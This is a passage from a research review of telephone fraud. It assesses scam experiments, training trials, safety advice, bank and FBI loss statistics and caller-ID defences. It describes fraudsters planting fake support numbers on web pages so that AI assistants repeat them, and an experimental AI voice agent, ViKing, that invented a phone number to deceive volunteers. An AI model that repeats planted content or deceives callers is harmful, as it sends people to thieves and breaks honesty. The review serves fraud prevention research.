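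People who know they are in a study about scams are on their guard, so they may say they would never read out a card number because that is the sensible answer. They also have nothing to lose, so they may say they might. A recording can't adapt to the listener, whereas a real fraudster hears the doubt in the victim's voice and changes his story, as the man who spoke to Marcia Smith did when her bank asked questions. Of these four experiments, only the one with older adults had a caller who could do this, though an AI system talked to volunteers live in the ViKing experiment.

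When people haven't consented to an experiment, researchers can observe what they really do but must limit what they ask for. Tu and colleagues asked for four digits and threw them away. Yu and colleagues planned to explain the deception to their participants in person, but the pandemic disrupted this, and they hadn't finished when the paper came out almost two years after the calls. An ethics board is unlikely to let a researcher persuade an 85-year-old to move her savings, so none of the four experiments covers the later part of the fraud, in which the victim authorises a transfer while the thief stays on the line. Giving away four digits shows that someone trusts the caller, but many people who would do that would balk at sending $20,000.

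The hotline test would be easier to defend, because the volunteers could agree in advance to a study of AI assistants and the researcher who answered the phone could explain the deception within seconds. But it would not show whether the volunteers would pay.

### Why the rates do not multiply

These results can't be combined with the ones on assistants to estimate how many people who see a false number in an assistant's answer would fall for the fraud. In the HAT-Lab experiment, people with only a disclaimer missed about 91% of the attacks, and in Chicago 16.4% of those contacted converted. Multiplying the two gives about 15%, but nobody in the HAT-Lab experiment rang a number, and the 16.4% is a share of a group that includes hundreds of people who never spoke to anyone.

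The equation for the chance of a loss requires the rate at which people comply once they have placed the call themselves. In Yu and colleagues' data, 17 people called in and 12 complied. The 51% rate for people who answered the agent's call would predict about 9, and the 16.4% rate for everyone contacted would predict about 3. With so few callers, the difference between 9 and 12 may be luck, but 3 is plainly wrong because the 16.4% already accounts for the chance that the person and the agent speak at all.

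The 71% can't simply go into the equation either. To ring the Retirement Protection Task Force, people had to believe an unexpected letter from an agency that does not exist, so they were probably more trusting than average. Customers who ring a number from an assistant's answer have only looked up a real company and may be as careful as anyone, which would make their rate lower than 71%. But they are ringing about a problem of their own, and most of the objections that protected the staff in Arizona would not occur to them, which would make it higher. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

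## Trials of training, warnings and advice

Some of the Arizona staff did not believe the recorded call because they knew that the IRS does not make calls like that, which suggests that public warnings can work. To measure the effect of training, researchers train some people, leave similar people untrained, and then try to deceive both groups. Few have done this by telephone, so most of the evidence comes from simulated phishing emails. None of the trials described here involved a planted support number.

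### Two trials by telephone

*Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which four students rang 48 academics at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The caller said that the academic's computer was sending spam, and asked them to open a link, enter their employee number, then download and run a program. Some departments had already received a card holder printed with "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." and a leaflet explaining how telephone scammers work. Of the academics who had received neither, 12 of 26 (46%) ran the program, compared with 1 of 11 (9%) called a week after the leaflet and 6 of 11 (55%) called two weeks after it.

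Bullée and colleagues conclude that awareness campaigns work only in the short term. In a group of 11, a rate of 9% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. They report that chance would produce the gap between the untrained and one-week groups about one time in 32, but the approximation they used is unreliable for such small groups. An exact calculation gives about one time in 17.

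The trial's design is another reason for doubt. The researchers gave the leaflet to whole departments, and all 48 people came from nine research groups, so one unusually careful group could account for the good result. They also counted anyone who could not remember the leaflet as untrained. About two-thirds of the potential participants were due to receive it, or roughly 32 of the 48, but the trained groups contain only 22. Some of the missing ten or so probably ignored the leaflet, and counting inattentive people as untrained makes the training look better than it was. The trial is fair evidence that many academics will run a stranger's program, but weak evidence that a leaflet helps for a week and weaker evidence that the benefit disappears in the second week.

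Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Sounds Vishy*, tested warnings on more people in a less realistic setting. Their AI voice agent, ViKing, rang 240 volunteers, each playing the secretary of an invented company. Each volunteer had a list of public and sensitive company details and took three calls, two of them harmless. In the other, the agent posed as a partner company's chief executive, an IT technician or a personnel officer, and tried to get the secretary's password, her Social Security number or her chief executive's direct number. Overall, 124 volunteers (52%) gave the information away.

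The researchers ran the experiment in four waves of 60 people and made the instructions more explicit each time:

| What the volunteers heard beforehand | Gave the information | Refused outright | Put the caller off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 (77%) | 6 | 6 |
| Do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) | 5 | 16 |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 (38%) | 25 | 11 |
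| A video about caution, and news of telephone attacks on the company | 20 (33%) | 25 | 15 |

The few remaining volunteers gave false information or had a technical problem. The general instruction in the second wave did not increase outright refusals, although more people stalled. Refusals rose from 5 to 25 when the instructions listed examples such as passwords and direct phone numbers. Disclosure of the chief executive's number fell from 85% to 40% at that step. Many volunteers apparently had not realised that this number was secret, so the 77% partly reflects people who did not know the rules of the job they were role-playing.

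The fall from 77% to 33% is too large to be luck, but the volunteers heard the warnings just before the calls, and the secrets were not their own. The waves also ran one after another, so the people who signed up may have differed between waves. The experiment supports telling people exactly what to refuse, shortly before they need to know, but it doesn't show whether they would remember a month later.

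A warning may have to counteract the caller's persuasion throughout the conversation. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) compared 30 people who received a single warning in a simulated telephone scam with 30 who received none. The warned group was slightly more suspicious on average, but a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in three. Groups of 30 can reliably reveal only a large effect, so the result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

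### Large email trials

The strongest trials of workplace training used fake phishing emails. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of these emails at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system with 19,789 employees in the study. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Employees who clicked the link in a fake email saw one of four kinds of training page if they were in a training group, or an error message if they were in the control group.

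Across ten emails, the trained groups clicked an average of 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email mattered far more. A notice about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, compared with 30.8% for one about vacation policy.

Part of the explanation is that the training reached few people. Employees saw a training page only if they clicked, and in a typical round about 10% did. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people finished only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than those who received one but did not finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because employees who finished a page of plain text did not improve.

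The hospital also required a yearly security course, and employees who had just taken it clicked as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier. Either the course had no effect or its effect faded within a month. It's impossible to tell which from the records, because every employee was supposed to take the course.

Other controlled trials give similar results. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier 15-month trial of 14,000 employees by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, in which trained staff did worse than untrained staff. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small improvement, but people who received only an email threatening consequences improved just as much, so the benefit may come more from the reminder than from the lesson. It also found that a lesson at a quieter time worked as well as an immediate one, that rewards did not help, and that training could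 make employees overconfident. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) presents another large study as a reproduction of the negative findings.

The most favourable recent result is in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), a 12-month study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short lesson before resuming work. The failure rate was 8.5% in January, before the lessons began, and averaged 4.2% in the last quarter of the year.

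The study had no untrained group to compare with that halving. The researchers used 31 emails, whose success rates ranged from zero to 36%, and changed the mix from month to month, so weaker emails could produce the same decline. About 70% of the employees who failed once never failed again, which Tóth and colleagues also credit to the lessons. But people failed only 5.1% of the emails overall. If everyone had a 5.1% chance of failing each of ten emails and learned nothing, 78% of those who failed at all would still have failed only once.

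The figures on new staff are more suggestive. During hiring periods, newcomers made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of the failures. The lessons may explain some of that difference, though newcomers also know less about what a normal message at the company looks like.

### Letters to people who had already paid a scammer

A randomised trial by post produced a clearer benefit. The US Postal Inspection Service intercepts envelopes sent to addresses where scammers collect payments. In *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023) used return addresses from these envelopes, collected over 17 months, to find people who had sent money to a fake lottery, prize or psychic. Most of those who later answered a survey were over 70, and about three-quarters of the addresses belonged to long-term repeat victims.

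The researchers sent one group a letter from the Inspection Service saying that the recipients had paid a scammer, might hear from other scammers, and could learn to spot such offers. Another group got the letter and then further mailings, two weeks apart, under the slogan "Be a Fraud Fighter". A control group got nothing. The Inspection Service then watched for new payments for about four months.

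In the control group, 219 of 766 addresses (28.6%) sent another payment. The rate was 26.2% after the single letter, a difference chance could easily explain, and 23.5% after the series. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the series and the control group about 3% of the time (p = 0.029), according to *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026). About 20 households would have to receive the series to stop one from paying again during the period. A conference abstract, *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024), puts the relative reduction at 22.4%, but the counts in the full report give 17.9%.

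The researchers removed an address if any mail they sent there was returned, and removed more addresses from the group that received the most mail. This difference probably didn't create the benefit, because the gap across all the addresses originally assigned is still about five points if nobody at the removed addresses sent a payment.

Langton and colleagues had hoped to include 10,000 addresses and monitor them for up to a year, but the trial was smaller and shorter because fewer victims' envelopes came in than expected and the contractor who intercepted them at JFK Airport left. Some of the mailings went out during the four months of monitoring, so the trial doesn't show how long the benefit lasted after the mailings stopped. The letters don't seem to have been very memorable. About a third of survey respondents recalled the letter and about 60% did not, according to the paper's figures,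 although Langton and colleagues write that about 60% did.

Still, this is the only trial described here that measured real money sent to criminals. Unlike a standard course, the letters told recipients that they had paid a scammer, and the series repeatedly reminded them of the danger.

### Why the trials disagree

The trials tested people at different times after the training, counted different things as failure, and compared the trained people with different groups.

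| Trial | Time from training to test | What counted as failure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figueiredo and colleagues | Minutes | Telling a caller an invented secret | Earlier volunteers who got less warning | 77% down to 33% |
| Bullée and colleagues | One or two weeks | Running a stranger's program | Colleagues with no leaflet, or no memory of one | 46% against 9% after one week and 55% after two |
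| Ho and colleagues | About a month or more | Clicking a link | Random group that saw an error page | 1.7 points lower |
| Tóth and colleagues | About a month or more | Clicking, downloading or submitting details | The same companies in January | 8.5% down to 4.2% |
| Langton and colleagues | Up to four months, with reminders | Posting a payment to a scammer | Random group that got no letters | 28.6% against 23.5% |

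The largest effect appeared when the test came minutes after the warning. Laboratory studies of email training also fit this pattern. Their volunteers often spent several minutes on the material and took a test soon afterwards, whereas people in the hospital glanced at a page and received the next fake email a month later.

Clicks and payments are also different kinds of mistake. A click takes a second, and a curious person may click without intending to go further. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether people would have entered a password. Someone who posts money to a scammer, or moves savings while a fraudster stays on the line, has had time to think and still believes the story. The letters are therefore a closer guide than click rates to the later stages of a telephone fraud.

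Without a suitable control group, researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same records. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 fake emails that a large university sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked saw a training page. Of those who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. This difference doesn't show that the page did harm, because some people click more than others anyway.

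A common remedy is to compare each employee with their own average. On this data, that comparison falsely suggests that a click and its training page reduce the chance of the next click by almost nine percentage points. Someone who clicks on two emails out of ten has an average of 20%. Excluding either click leaves one click in nine emails, or 11%, even if the person's behaviour never changed.

Hydari and colleagues used two other corrections. One gives less weight to clicks that an employee's record made likely. The other estimates each person's lasting tendency to click, partly from how they responded to their first email. With the second correction alone, they estimated that a click and its training page raised the chance of the next click by 1.4 points. With both, the estimate was 7.1 points. They treat these figures as the lower and upper limits of the real effect, but the limits depend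 on the statistical model. Because every clicker saw a training page, the study can't show whether clickers would have done worse without one.

The chance of another click rose by 6.2 points after a basic page, but hardly changed after a page that addressed emotions or mental shortcuts and urged people to report suspicious messages. There were only 17 campaigns, so some other difference between them could be responsible. The chance of another click rose by 11.1 points when the next email used identical tactics and by 4.1 points when it used completely different ones. People may have learned little that they could apply even to a similar trick, so there is no strong reason to expect lessons about email links to help them judge a telephone number.

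### "Hang up, look up the number and call back"

The usual advice against spoofed calls is to hang up, look up the organisation's number and call back. Hanging up also frees the victim from the caller's pressure. But if she asks an AI assistant for the number and it gives her a planted one, she will call another fraudster, convinced that she has checked.

The advice to look up a number and call it does not protect someone who gets a fraudster's number from an AI assistant, because she has already followed it by the time she speaks to the fraudster. Asking the person on the line for proof does not help either. When a volunteer in the ViKing experiment asked for a phone number, the AI agent invented one and said, "I understand the need for verification."

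A safer rule would tell people to get the phone number from a source that a fraudster can't change by publishing a web page. For a bank customer, the simplest source is her bank card, which she already has and can read without a password or internet connection. This fails if she has lost the card, and it doesn't help customers of most of the travel companies in the documented cases. A traveller could use the number in an old booking confirmation, if the confirmation is genuine.

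A bank's own app is also a good source for its phone number, if the customer already has the genuine app and can get into it. She may be locked out, since a locked account is one of the emergencies that fraudsters write their pages for. The number also has to be easy to find in the app, as Rivlin's trouble with the cruise line's app suggests.

Customers can memorize a short code for reaching their bank, such as Britain's 159, so they need not look it up. But the code helps only people who already know it and whose bank takes part. Someone who asks an assistant for the code is relying on the assistant again, and an attacker could use a planted page to claim that the code has changed.

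For most bank customers, "use the number on your card" seems the best single instruction, with a short code for people who don't have their card with them. None of the trials above compared these options. The nearest evidence is HAT-Lab's finding that warnings worked best when people could check quickly, which favours the card. Of the 116 volunteers in the ViKing experiment who withheld the information, 48 did so by putting the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. Some people will evidently insist on another channel, but these volunteers did not have to find a genuine number themselves.

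A small addition to the proposed hotline experiment could settle the question. Researchers could give volunteers different advice, wait a month, present them with a disputed card charge, and record which number each person dials.

Customers also need a rule that still works after they have rung the wrong number. "Don't give information to strangers who call you" doesn't help then, because the customers made the call and expect security questions. A better rule would be to end any call in which someone asks them to move money to keep it safe, or to give their bank a false reason for a payment, which Marcia Smith's caller twice asked her to do. This rule is also specific, like the instructions that led most ViKing volunteers to keep the secret.

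### What training can do, and for how long

A single leaflet or lesson probably helps for days or weeks. Bullée and colleagues' trial is too small to give a precise figure, but other evidence also suggests the benefit is brief. Reviewing earlier work, Ho and colleagues report that security quiz scores rise after training and fall back to their old level within four or five months, and in one study within a month. The letters to fraud victims suggest that a benefit can last for months if the reminders continue, at least among people who have already lost money.

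The benefit is probably modest. If a campaign about fake support numbers reached everyone and cut losses by 18%, as the letters did for repeat payments, the ten losses in the invented example at the beginning would fall to about eight. Even that is optimistic, because most people would be hearing about a danger they had never encountered. Among first-time victims in the mail trial, the rate fell only from 8.9% to 6.5%, a difference of two people.

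Some people still recommend training. Tóth and colleagues think that it must be continuous and compulsory, and that the disappointing trials tested lessons employees could ignore. Proofpoint, which supplied the platform for the hospital trial, argues that cognitive and learning science would have predicted the poor results, and offers advice on improving the programmes. It has a commercial interest because it sells such programmes, but the hospital's records do support its view that people learn little from a page they close in seconds. The records don't show that compulsion would help, because the hospital's yearly course was compulsory and showed no benefit. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) calls the subject "hotly-debated" and brings together three experts to discuss why many programmes fail to change behaviour and how to measure success better.

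The case for training is stronger for bank customers than for hospital staff. An attacker who wants to break into a hospital may need only one employee to click a phishing link. If training cuts the click rate from 10% to 8.3%, the chance that at least one person in a group of 100 clicks stays above 99.9%. When the target is an individual's savings, each person who hesitates avoids a loss, so even a small reduction in the number of victims brings a proportionate benefit.

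As an alternative to training, Ho and colleagues suggest that hospitals spend their money on security keys, or on password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. These tools help against account takeover, but they don't detect a wrong telephone number or stop a customer from approving a transfer herself.

Banks could copy the mail campaign at little cost, because they know which customers have reported a fraud. Graphika found that the Apple Pay fraudsters were targeting people who wanted to report an earlier fraud. So a message sent just after a report, giving the bank's real phone number, would reach people when they are most likely to look for one.

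## What bank and telephone records show

UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, publishes combined figures for the frauds that customers report to their banks. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) records £576.4 million in losses to authorised push payment fraud in 2025, 19% more than in 2024, across 248,070 cases. Each case is one account that lost money, so a person who loses money from two accounts counts twice, and a payment that the bank stopped doesn't count.

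These figures cover the end of the fraud, when the victim loses money, a stage that the telephone experiments could not ethically test. They are much less informative about how each fraud began, although UK Finance publishes a table of where frauds originate.

### Where British victims say the fraud started

| Origin | Share of cases, 2022 | Share of cases, 2025 | Share of losses, 2022 | Share of losses, 2025 |
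|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 78% | 66% | 36% | 32% |
| Telecommunications | 18% | 17% | 45% | 28% |
| Email | 2% | 1% | 12% | 7% |
| Other | 1% | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Unknown | 1% | 11% | 4% | 24% |

Two-thirds of the cases in 2025 started online, but these accounted for a third of the money lost. Most APP cases (71%) are purchase scams, in which the victim pays for something that never arrives. Their average loss is £671. Frauds that start by telephone are rarer, but the average loss is larger. If the shares in the table hold for all APP fraud, the average loss was about £1,100 for cases that started online, £3,800 for those that started through telecommunications and £5,100 for those of unknown origin.

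The telecommunications share of losses, which presumably covers text messages as well as calls, fell from 45% to 28% in three years. This table alone cannot show whether telephone fraud declined, because the unknown share rose from 4% to 24% over the same period and banks may simply have become less able to say how frauds began. The two shares together hardly changed (49% and 52%). At least some of the fall seems real, though, because UK Finance's separate count by type of scam shows a drop in losses to fraudsters posing as a bank, the police or another organisation, who often make contact by phone or text. Those losses fell from £177.6 million in 2022 to £92.4 million in 2025.

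The table doesn't support the suggestion in City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* that the two-thirds of cases that started online are a sign of criminals using AI. The online share of cases fell every year from 2022 to 2025, while AI tools were spreading quickly, and criminals can post a fake advertisement for a second-hand car without AI. City AM also reports UK Finance's point that AI helps criminals write better messages, send more of them and mimic people, which concerns criminals' use of AI rather than victims' use of it.

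UK Finance recorded APP losses of £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% from a year earlier, and 138,345 cases, up 25%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The share of cases that began online fell to 58% and the share that began through telecommunications fell to 16%, but each group accounted for 33% of losses. The telecommunications share of losses rose for the first time since the series began in 2022. This could reflect more telephone fraud, but a few very large cases can also shift the share of losses over six months.

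UK Finance also revises its figures. It puts total payment fraud in the first half of 2026 at £659.5 million, 8% higher than a year earlier, which implies about £611 million for the first half of 2025. But its *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) gave £629.3 million for those months, which would make the rise only 5%. A year-on-year change of a few percentage points therefore means little, though a rise of 22% is probably too large for revisions to explain.

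### How a bank records the origin

The origin figures come from the Best Practice Standards system, a secure platform that banks use to alert each other about stolen money. When a customer reports a fraudulent transfer, her bank opens a case on the platform, and the bank that received the money can try to freeze it. Her bank then investigates and closes the case. The platform totals the closed cases, including the origin each victim reported, and UK Finance receives the totals.

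UK Finance cannot look at individual cases and doesn't check the quality of the data banks enter, though it says the results are consistent with other fraud data. It warns that victims don't always know where the fraud began, and that the figures "cannot be considered definitive". The figures also exclude cases that are still open.

UK Finance also has an interest in the result, because it wants the law to make technology and telecommunications companies contribute to the cost of preventing fraud. A table in which most cases start outside the banks helps that argument. There is no sign that banks distort their entries for this reason, and if they did, the share of losses listed as unknown would probably not have grown to 24%.

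The shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so each case apparently gets a single origin. That works for a victim who sees a fake advertisement and pays the seller, but not for the woman in the composite case. If the bank asks how she came into contact with the thief, she will probably say by telephone. If it asks where she got the number, she may say she looked it up online. If she says only that she rang the bank, as she believed at the time, a busy employee might enter "unknown". All three answers are honest, but each could put the same fraud in a different row of the table.

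UK Finance's wording doesn't settle which channel counts as the origin, because it describes cases as starting online, originating online and being "enabled by" online sources. In the composite case, the assistant's answer started the fraud and the telephone call enabled it. A false alert in an email summary is even harder to classify, because email is a fourth plausible origin.

The published categories do not include AI assistants. If a victim correctly reports that a planted number came from an AI answer, the case would go under "online", along with cases that began on marketplaces, social media, dating sites and ordinary search results. Some banks may record more detail in their own files, but it would be lost when the platform adds up the cases. Adding "AI assistant" to the list of origins would help only with victims who remember and mention it. It would be better to replace the single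 origin with separate entries for where the victim found the contact details and how she and the fraudster talked. The bank could then identify a call to a planted number even if it never asked about AI.

### Where the loss would be counted

The origin table covers only APP fraud. UK Finance publishes no origins for unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment, so these figures include a call's origin only if the victim makes the payment. The frauds below could all start with the same false phone number in an AI answer.

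| How the fraud ends | UK Finance category | Cases, 2025 | Losses, 2025 | Origin published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim moves her savings to a "safe" account | Impersonation of police or bank staff | 6,016 | £55.5m | For APP fraud as a whole |
| The victim makes a transfer to a fake utility or government office | Other impersonation | 18,435 | £36.9m | For APP fraud as a whole |
| The victim makes a transfer for a ticket that does not exist | Purchase scam | 175,809 | £118.1m | For APP fraud as a whole |
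| The fraudster shops with her card details | Remote purchase fraud | 3,196,962 | £423.5m | No |
| The fraudster logs in to her account with her password and code | Remote banking fraud | 37,646 | £104.4m | No |
| The call centre makes the booking and overcharges her | Probably none | – | – | – |

UK Finance defines impersonation of police or bank staff as a scam in which "the criminal contacts the victim". Someone who finds a planted phone number contacts the criminal instead, but a bank would probably still use this category because it is the closest match.

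Cash is another gap in the records. UK Finance sorts APP fraud into six kinds of bank payment, none of which covers handing cash to a courier. If Marcia Smith had been a British customer, the $37,000 she wired to Hong Kong would have counted as APP fraud, but the cash a courier collected from her door probably would not.

Most of the documented victims of fake phone numbers in AI answers lost money through a card, as Alex Rivlin did. Their losses would fall in the remote purchase category, which has 3.2 million cases with an average loss of £132. If AI answers led to a hypothetical 10,000 such cases a year in Britain, they would make up 0.3% of the category, too few to notice in a total that grew by 13% in 2025.

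### How many cases could have started with AI

The number of bank and police impersonation cases sets a rough ceiling on how many could have started with an AI answer. There were 6,016 in 2025, which made up 2.4% of APP cases and just under 10% of APP losses. Even if all of them had started with an AI answer and every victim had reported an online origin instead of a telephone call, the online share of cases would have risen by at most two or three percentage points, which is less than it fell between 2024 and 2025 for other reasons. AI answers could therefore be behind a large part of this kind of fraud without visibly changing the origin table.

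Total losses to bank and police impersonation put a ceiling on the harm AI assistants can have caused by sending British customers to fake bank lines. These scams cost £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest figure since the series began in 2020, and the number of cases fell by 23% in the year when reports of fake numbers in AI answers first became common. If AI assistants were sending many more customers to fake bank lines, the older methods must have declined even faster than the total. That is possible, but there is no evidence for it. The ceiling would be too low if many victims never told their bank, or if banks filed some of these cases under another type of scam.

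UK Finance credits the decline to advertising campaigns and to warnings that customers see while making a payment. These may have helped, but without a comparison group, their effect can't be separated from that of other changes since cases peaked at 29,406 in 2021. Another possible explanation is that fraudsters who pose as a bank have changed what they ask for. UK Finance reports that criminals increasingly talk customers into revealing one-time passcodes, which the criminals then use to shop online or to put the victim's card in a digital wallet on their own phone. When a caller asks for a code instead of a transfer to a "safe" account, the fraud falls into a different category, for which no data on origins is published. The annual figures don't show how often this has happened, but it means that impersonation losses could fall without a drop in fake bank calls.

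### American complaints

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints that people submit to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, whether or not their bank agrees that a fraud took place. In 2025 there were 1,008,597 complaints, with total losses of $20.9 billion across all means of payment, including cryptocurrency, gift cards and cash.

The FBI sorts these complaints mainly by type of crime and has no category for telephone fraud. A call to a fake Amazon or airline number would most naturally go under "Tech/Customer Support", which had 47,794 complaints and $2.13 billion in losses. Government impersonation had 32,424 complaints and $798 million in losses. Both categories also include frauds that involve no planted number, such as pop-up warnings and calls from strangers.

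The average loss in the FBI's customer support category is nearly $45,000, compared with about £9,200 for bank and police impersonation in Britain. The two averages count different losses, so the roughly fourfold gap is not evidence that American victims are more gullible or their fraudsters more skilled. Someone who has lost $50 has little reason to report it to the FBI, while a British bank records small losses because the customer wants the money back. The American figure also includes payments that British banks would not count, such as gold or cash collected by couriers. About 725 complaints in 2025 involved couriers, and those victims lost $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint.

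The American and British trends also differ. Security Point Break (2026) compares the FBI's figures with those for 2024 and finds that government impersonation complaints rose from 17,367 to 32,424 and losses to fake technical support rose from $1.46 billion to $2.13 billion. British losses to impersonation fell by 12% in the same year. The difference may be real, since British and American banks have different safeguards, or it may partly reflect more Americans learning they can complain to the FBI. Neither trend is strong evidence about AI assistants, since people in both countries use them.

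Counts of account takeover can be unstable even within one agency. In November 2025 the FBI warned of more than 5,100 complaints since January and losses above $262 million. Its annual report gives about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses for the full year. The count fell while losses rose by almost $100 million, which suggests that the FBI reclassified some complaints on review. The FBI is likely to count an American who gives a code to a fake bank employee under account takeover, while British figures may list a victim of the same call under card fraud or remote banking. Sums or ratios of British and American totals would therefore have no clear meaning.

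Unlike UK Finance, the FBI records AI involvement in complaints. It labelled 22,364 of them "AI Related", with losses of $893 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* says the FBI's report was the first in the series to include a section on AI. The label fits a cloned voice or a fake video more easily than a genuine AI product that repeats a fraudster's number, and a victim who thinks she looked up a support line would have no reason to mention AI. The $893 million is therefore neither an estimate of losses that began with an AI answer nor an upper limit on them.

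The age figures are more useful for judging the experiments. People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints and lost $7.7 billion, about $38,000 per complaint, against an average of $20,699 for all complaints. AARP's *New FBI Report* says their losses have risen about 60% since 2024 and that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has also found continued growth in fraud. The HAT-Lab experiment had few participants of that age, so it provides little evidence about the group that loses the most money. However, these losses cover all internet crime, and an investment scam on social media may call for different precautions from a false support number.

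### Calls that victims place

Victims' reports depend on memory, so researchers also study telephone fraud by recording calls. They usually use a telephone honeypot, a set of phone lines with no subscribers, used only to monitor incoming calls. Because no one has a legitimate reason to call these lines, most of the calls are unwanted. A recorded or synthetic voice can keep a caller on the line long enough for researchers to learn the purpose of the call. The method works well for studying fraudsters who dial large numbers of strangers.

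A telephone honeypot records incoming calls, so it misses fraudsters who plant a number on a web page and wait for victims to call. It does pick up some of the numbers that victims dial, because many recorded scam messages ask the listener to call back. But fraudsters who rely on AI answers do not need to send such messages, so a fall in unwanted calls to a honeypot would not show that their business was shrinking.

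Researchers can instead ring the fraudsters. *Dial One for Scam* (2016), a study of fake technical support, describes software that searched the web for pages that claimed the visitor's computer had a virus and trapped the visitor with a flood of alert boxes. The researchers chose pages at random and rang 60 of the numbers on them, once each. They let the scammers take remote control of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contained nothing of value, and recorded the conversations, the screen and the network traffic.

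A similar study could start from the phone numbers in AI answers. The 2016 researchers could be confident that a page with a false virus warning did not belong to an honest company, but a questionable airline number might lead to a thief, an expensive travel agency or an airline office that the company's website doesn't list. To tell these apart, the callers would probably have to ask for a specific booking, compare the price with the airline's own, and give the details of a card opened for the purpose to see whether anyone misused it. With a few hundred such calls, researchers could estimate how often a planted number leads to a request for a transfer, a card or a passcode, and therefore which British category, if any, would record the loss.

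## Detecting the fraud on the telephone side

Like the researchers' honeypots, most of the fraud defences that telephone companies run deal with calls that fraudsters make. They look for something wrong with the calling number, which is the victim's own when she dials a number from an AI assistant's answer.

### Signing the caller's number

SS7, a signalling system from the 1970s that still carries calls, cannot check the number a caller displays. Neither can SIP, its counterpart for internet calls. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues explain in *Robocalls* (2026) that the designers assumed only trusted companies would connect calls.

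The North American remedy is a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN, which American telephone companies had to adopt by June 2021 and Canadian ones by that November. The caller's company attaches a digitally signed token to the call, giving the caller's number and a grade. Grade A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. Grade B means it knows only the customer, and grade C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's company checks the signature. According to the FCC (2026), the American telecoms regulator, the result helps investigators trace calls and helps companies decide which to block or label.

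The token often gets lost on the way. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) explains that it travels only over internet-based links, so a call that crosses older equipment arrives unsigned. TransNexus, a call authentication firm, reports in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* that only 44.4% of calls arrived with a signature, and it blames the older links. A signature is also limited evidence, because it relies on the word of the company that signed. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reports that about a quarter of calls with grade B and a third of those with grade C were robocalls (automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice).

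Altwlkany and colleagues conclude that the standards have not been effective, and note that Americans received an average of 2.56 billion robocalls a month in 2025, the most since at least 2019. That count is a poor test of the standards because a robocaller who rents a number and displays it truthfully passes the check, so signing could reduce spoofing without reducing robocalls. A fairer measure would compare the share of scam calls that displayed someone else's number before and after 2021.

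Telephone companies can also block calls that display numbers nobody should be calling from. In Australia, the telecoms firm Symbio rejects calls that display an unallocated number or one on a "Do Not Originate" list, according to 1stream's *telstra spam protect*, a reseller's notice to customers. A bank can put its hotline on such a list if the hotline only receives calls, since any call that displays its number must be fake. ACMA (2026), the Australian communications regulator, reports that the country's telephone companies blocked more than 109.3 million scam calls from January to March 2026. It does not estimate how many people would have answered or believed those calls.

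Caller ID authentication does not protect someone who dials a planted number. Her phone company signs the call, probably with grade A because it knows her, and the fraudster's phone company can use the signature to confirm that she is who she appears to be. Her company receives no token verifying the person who answers. Authentication becomes useful only if the fraudster calls her back, for example as a "senior investigator" whose call displays the bank's real number.

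### A billion warnings

Some companies warn customers about incoming calls. Virgin Media O2's Call Defence, which the call-analysis firm Hiya supplies, analyses how each unfamiliar number behaves on the network and labels the call on the customer's screen before they answer. It also blocks known fraudulent calls. Virgin Media O2 (2026) announced in March that the service had labelled more than a billion calls since November 2024. By July, it was flagging almost 100 million calls a month.

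Virgin Media O2's count of a billion labelled calls does not measure how many frauds the labels prevented. The count covers suspected spam as well as suspected scams, so it includes sales calls that were merely annoying. It also grows as more customers get phones that can show the labels, which the company gives as a reason for the increase. Labelled calls still ring, but the headline of an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Virgin Media O2 Uses AI to Block Over 1 Billion Scam Calls*, describes them as blocked, which makes the service sound far more powerful than the company claims.

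The company's better evidence is that customers answer calls labelled "suspected scam" 42% less often than unlabelled calls, and that the labelled calls are 89% shorter. As a hypothetical example, if customers answered 50% of unlabelled calls, they would still answer 29% of labelled ones.

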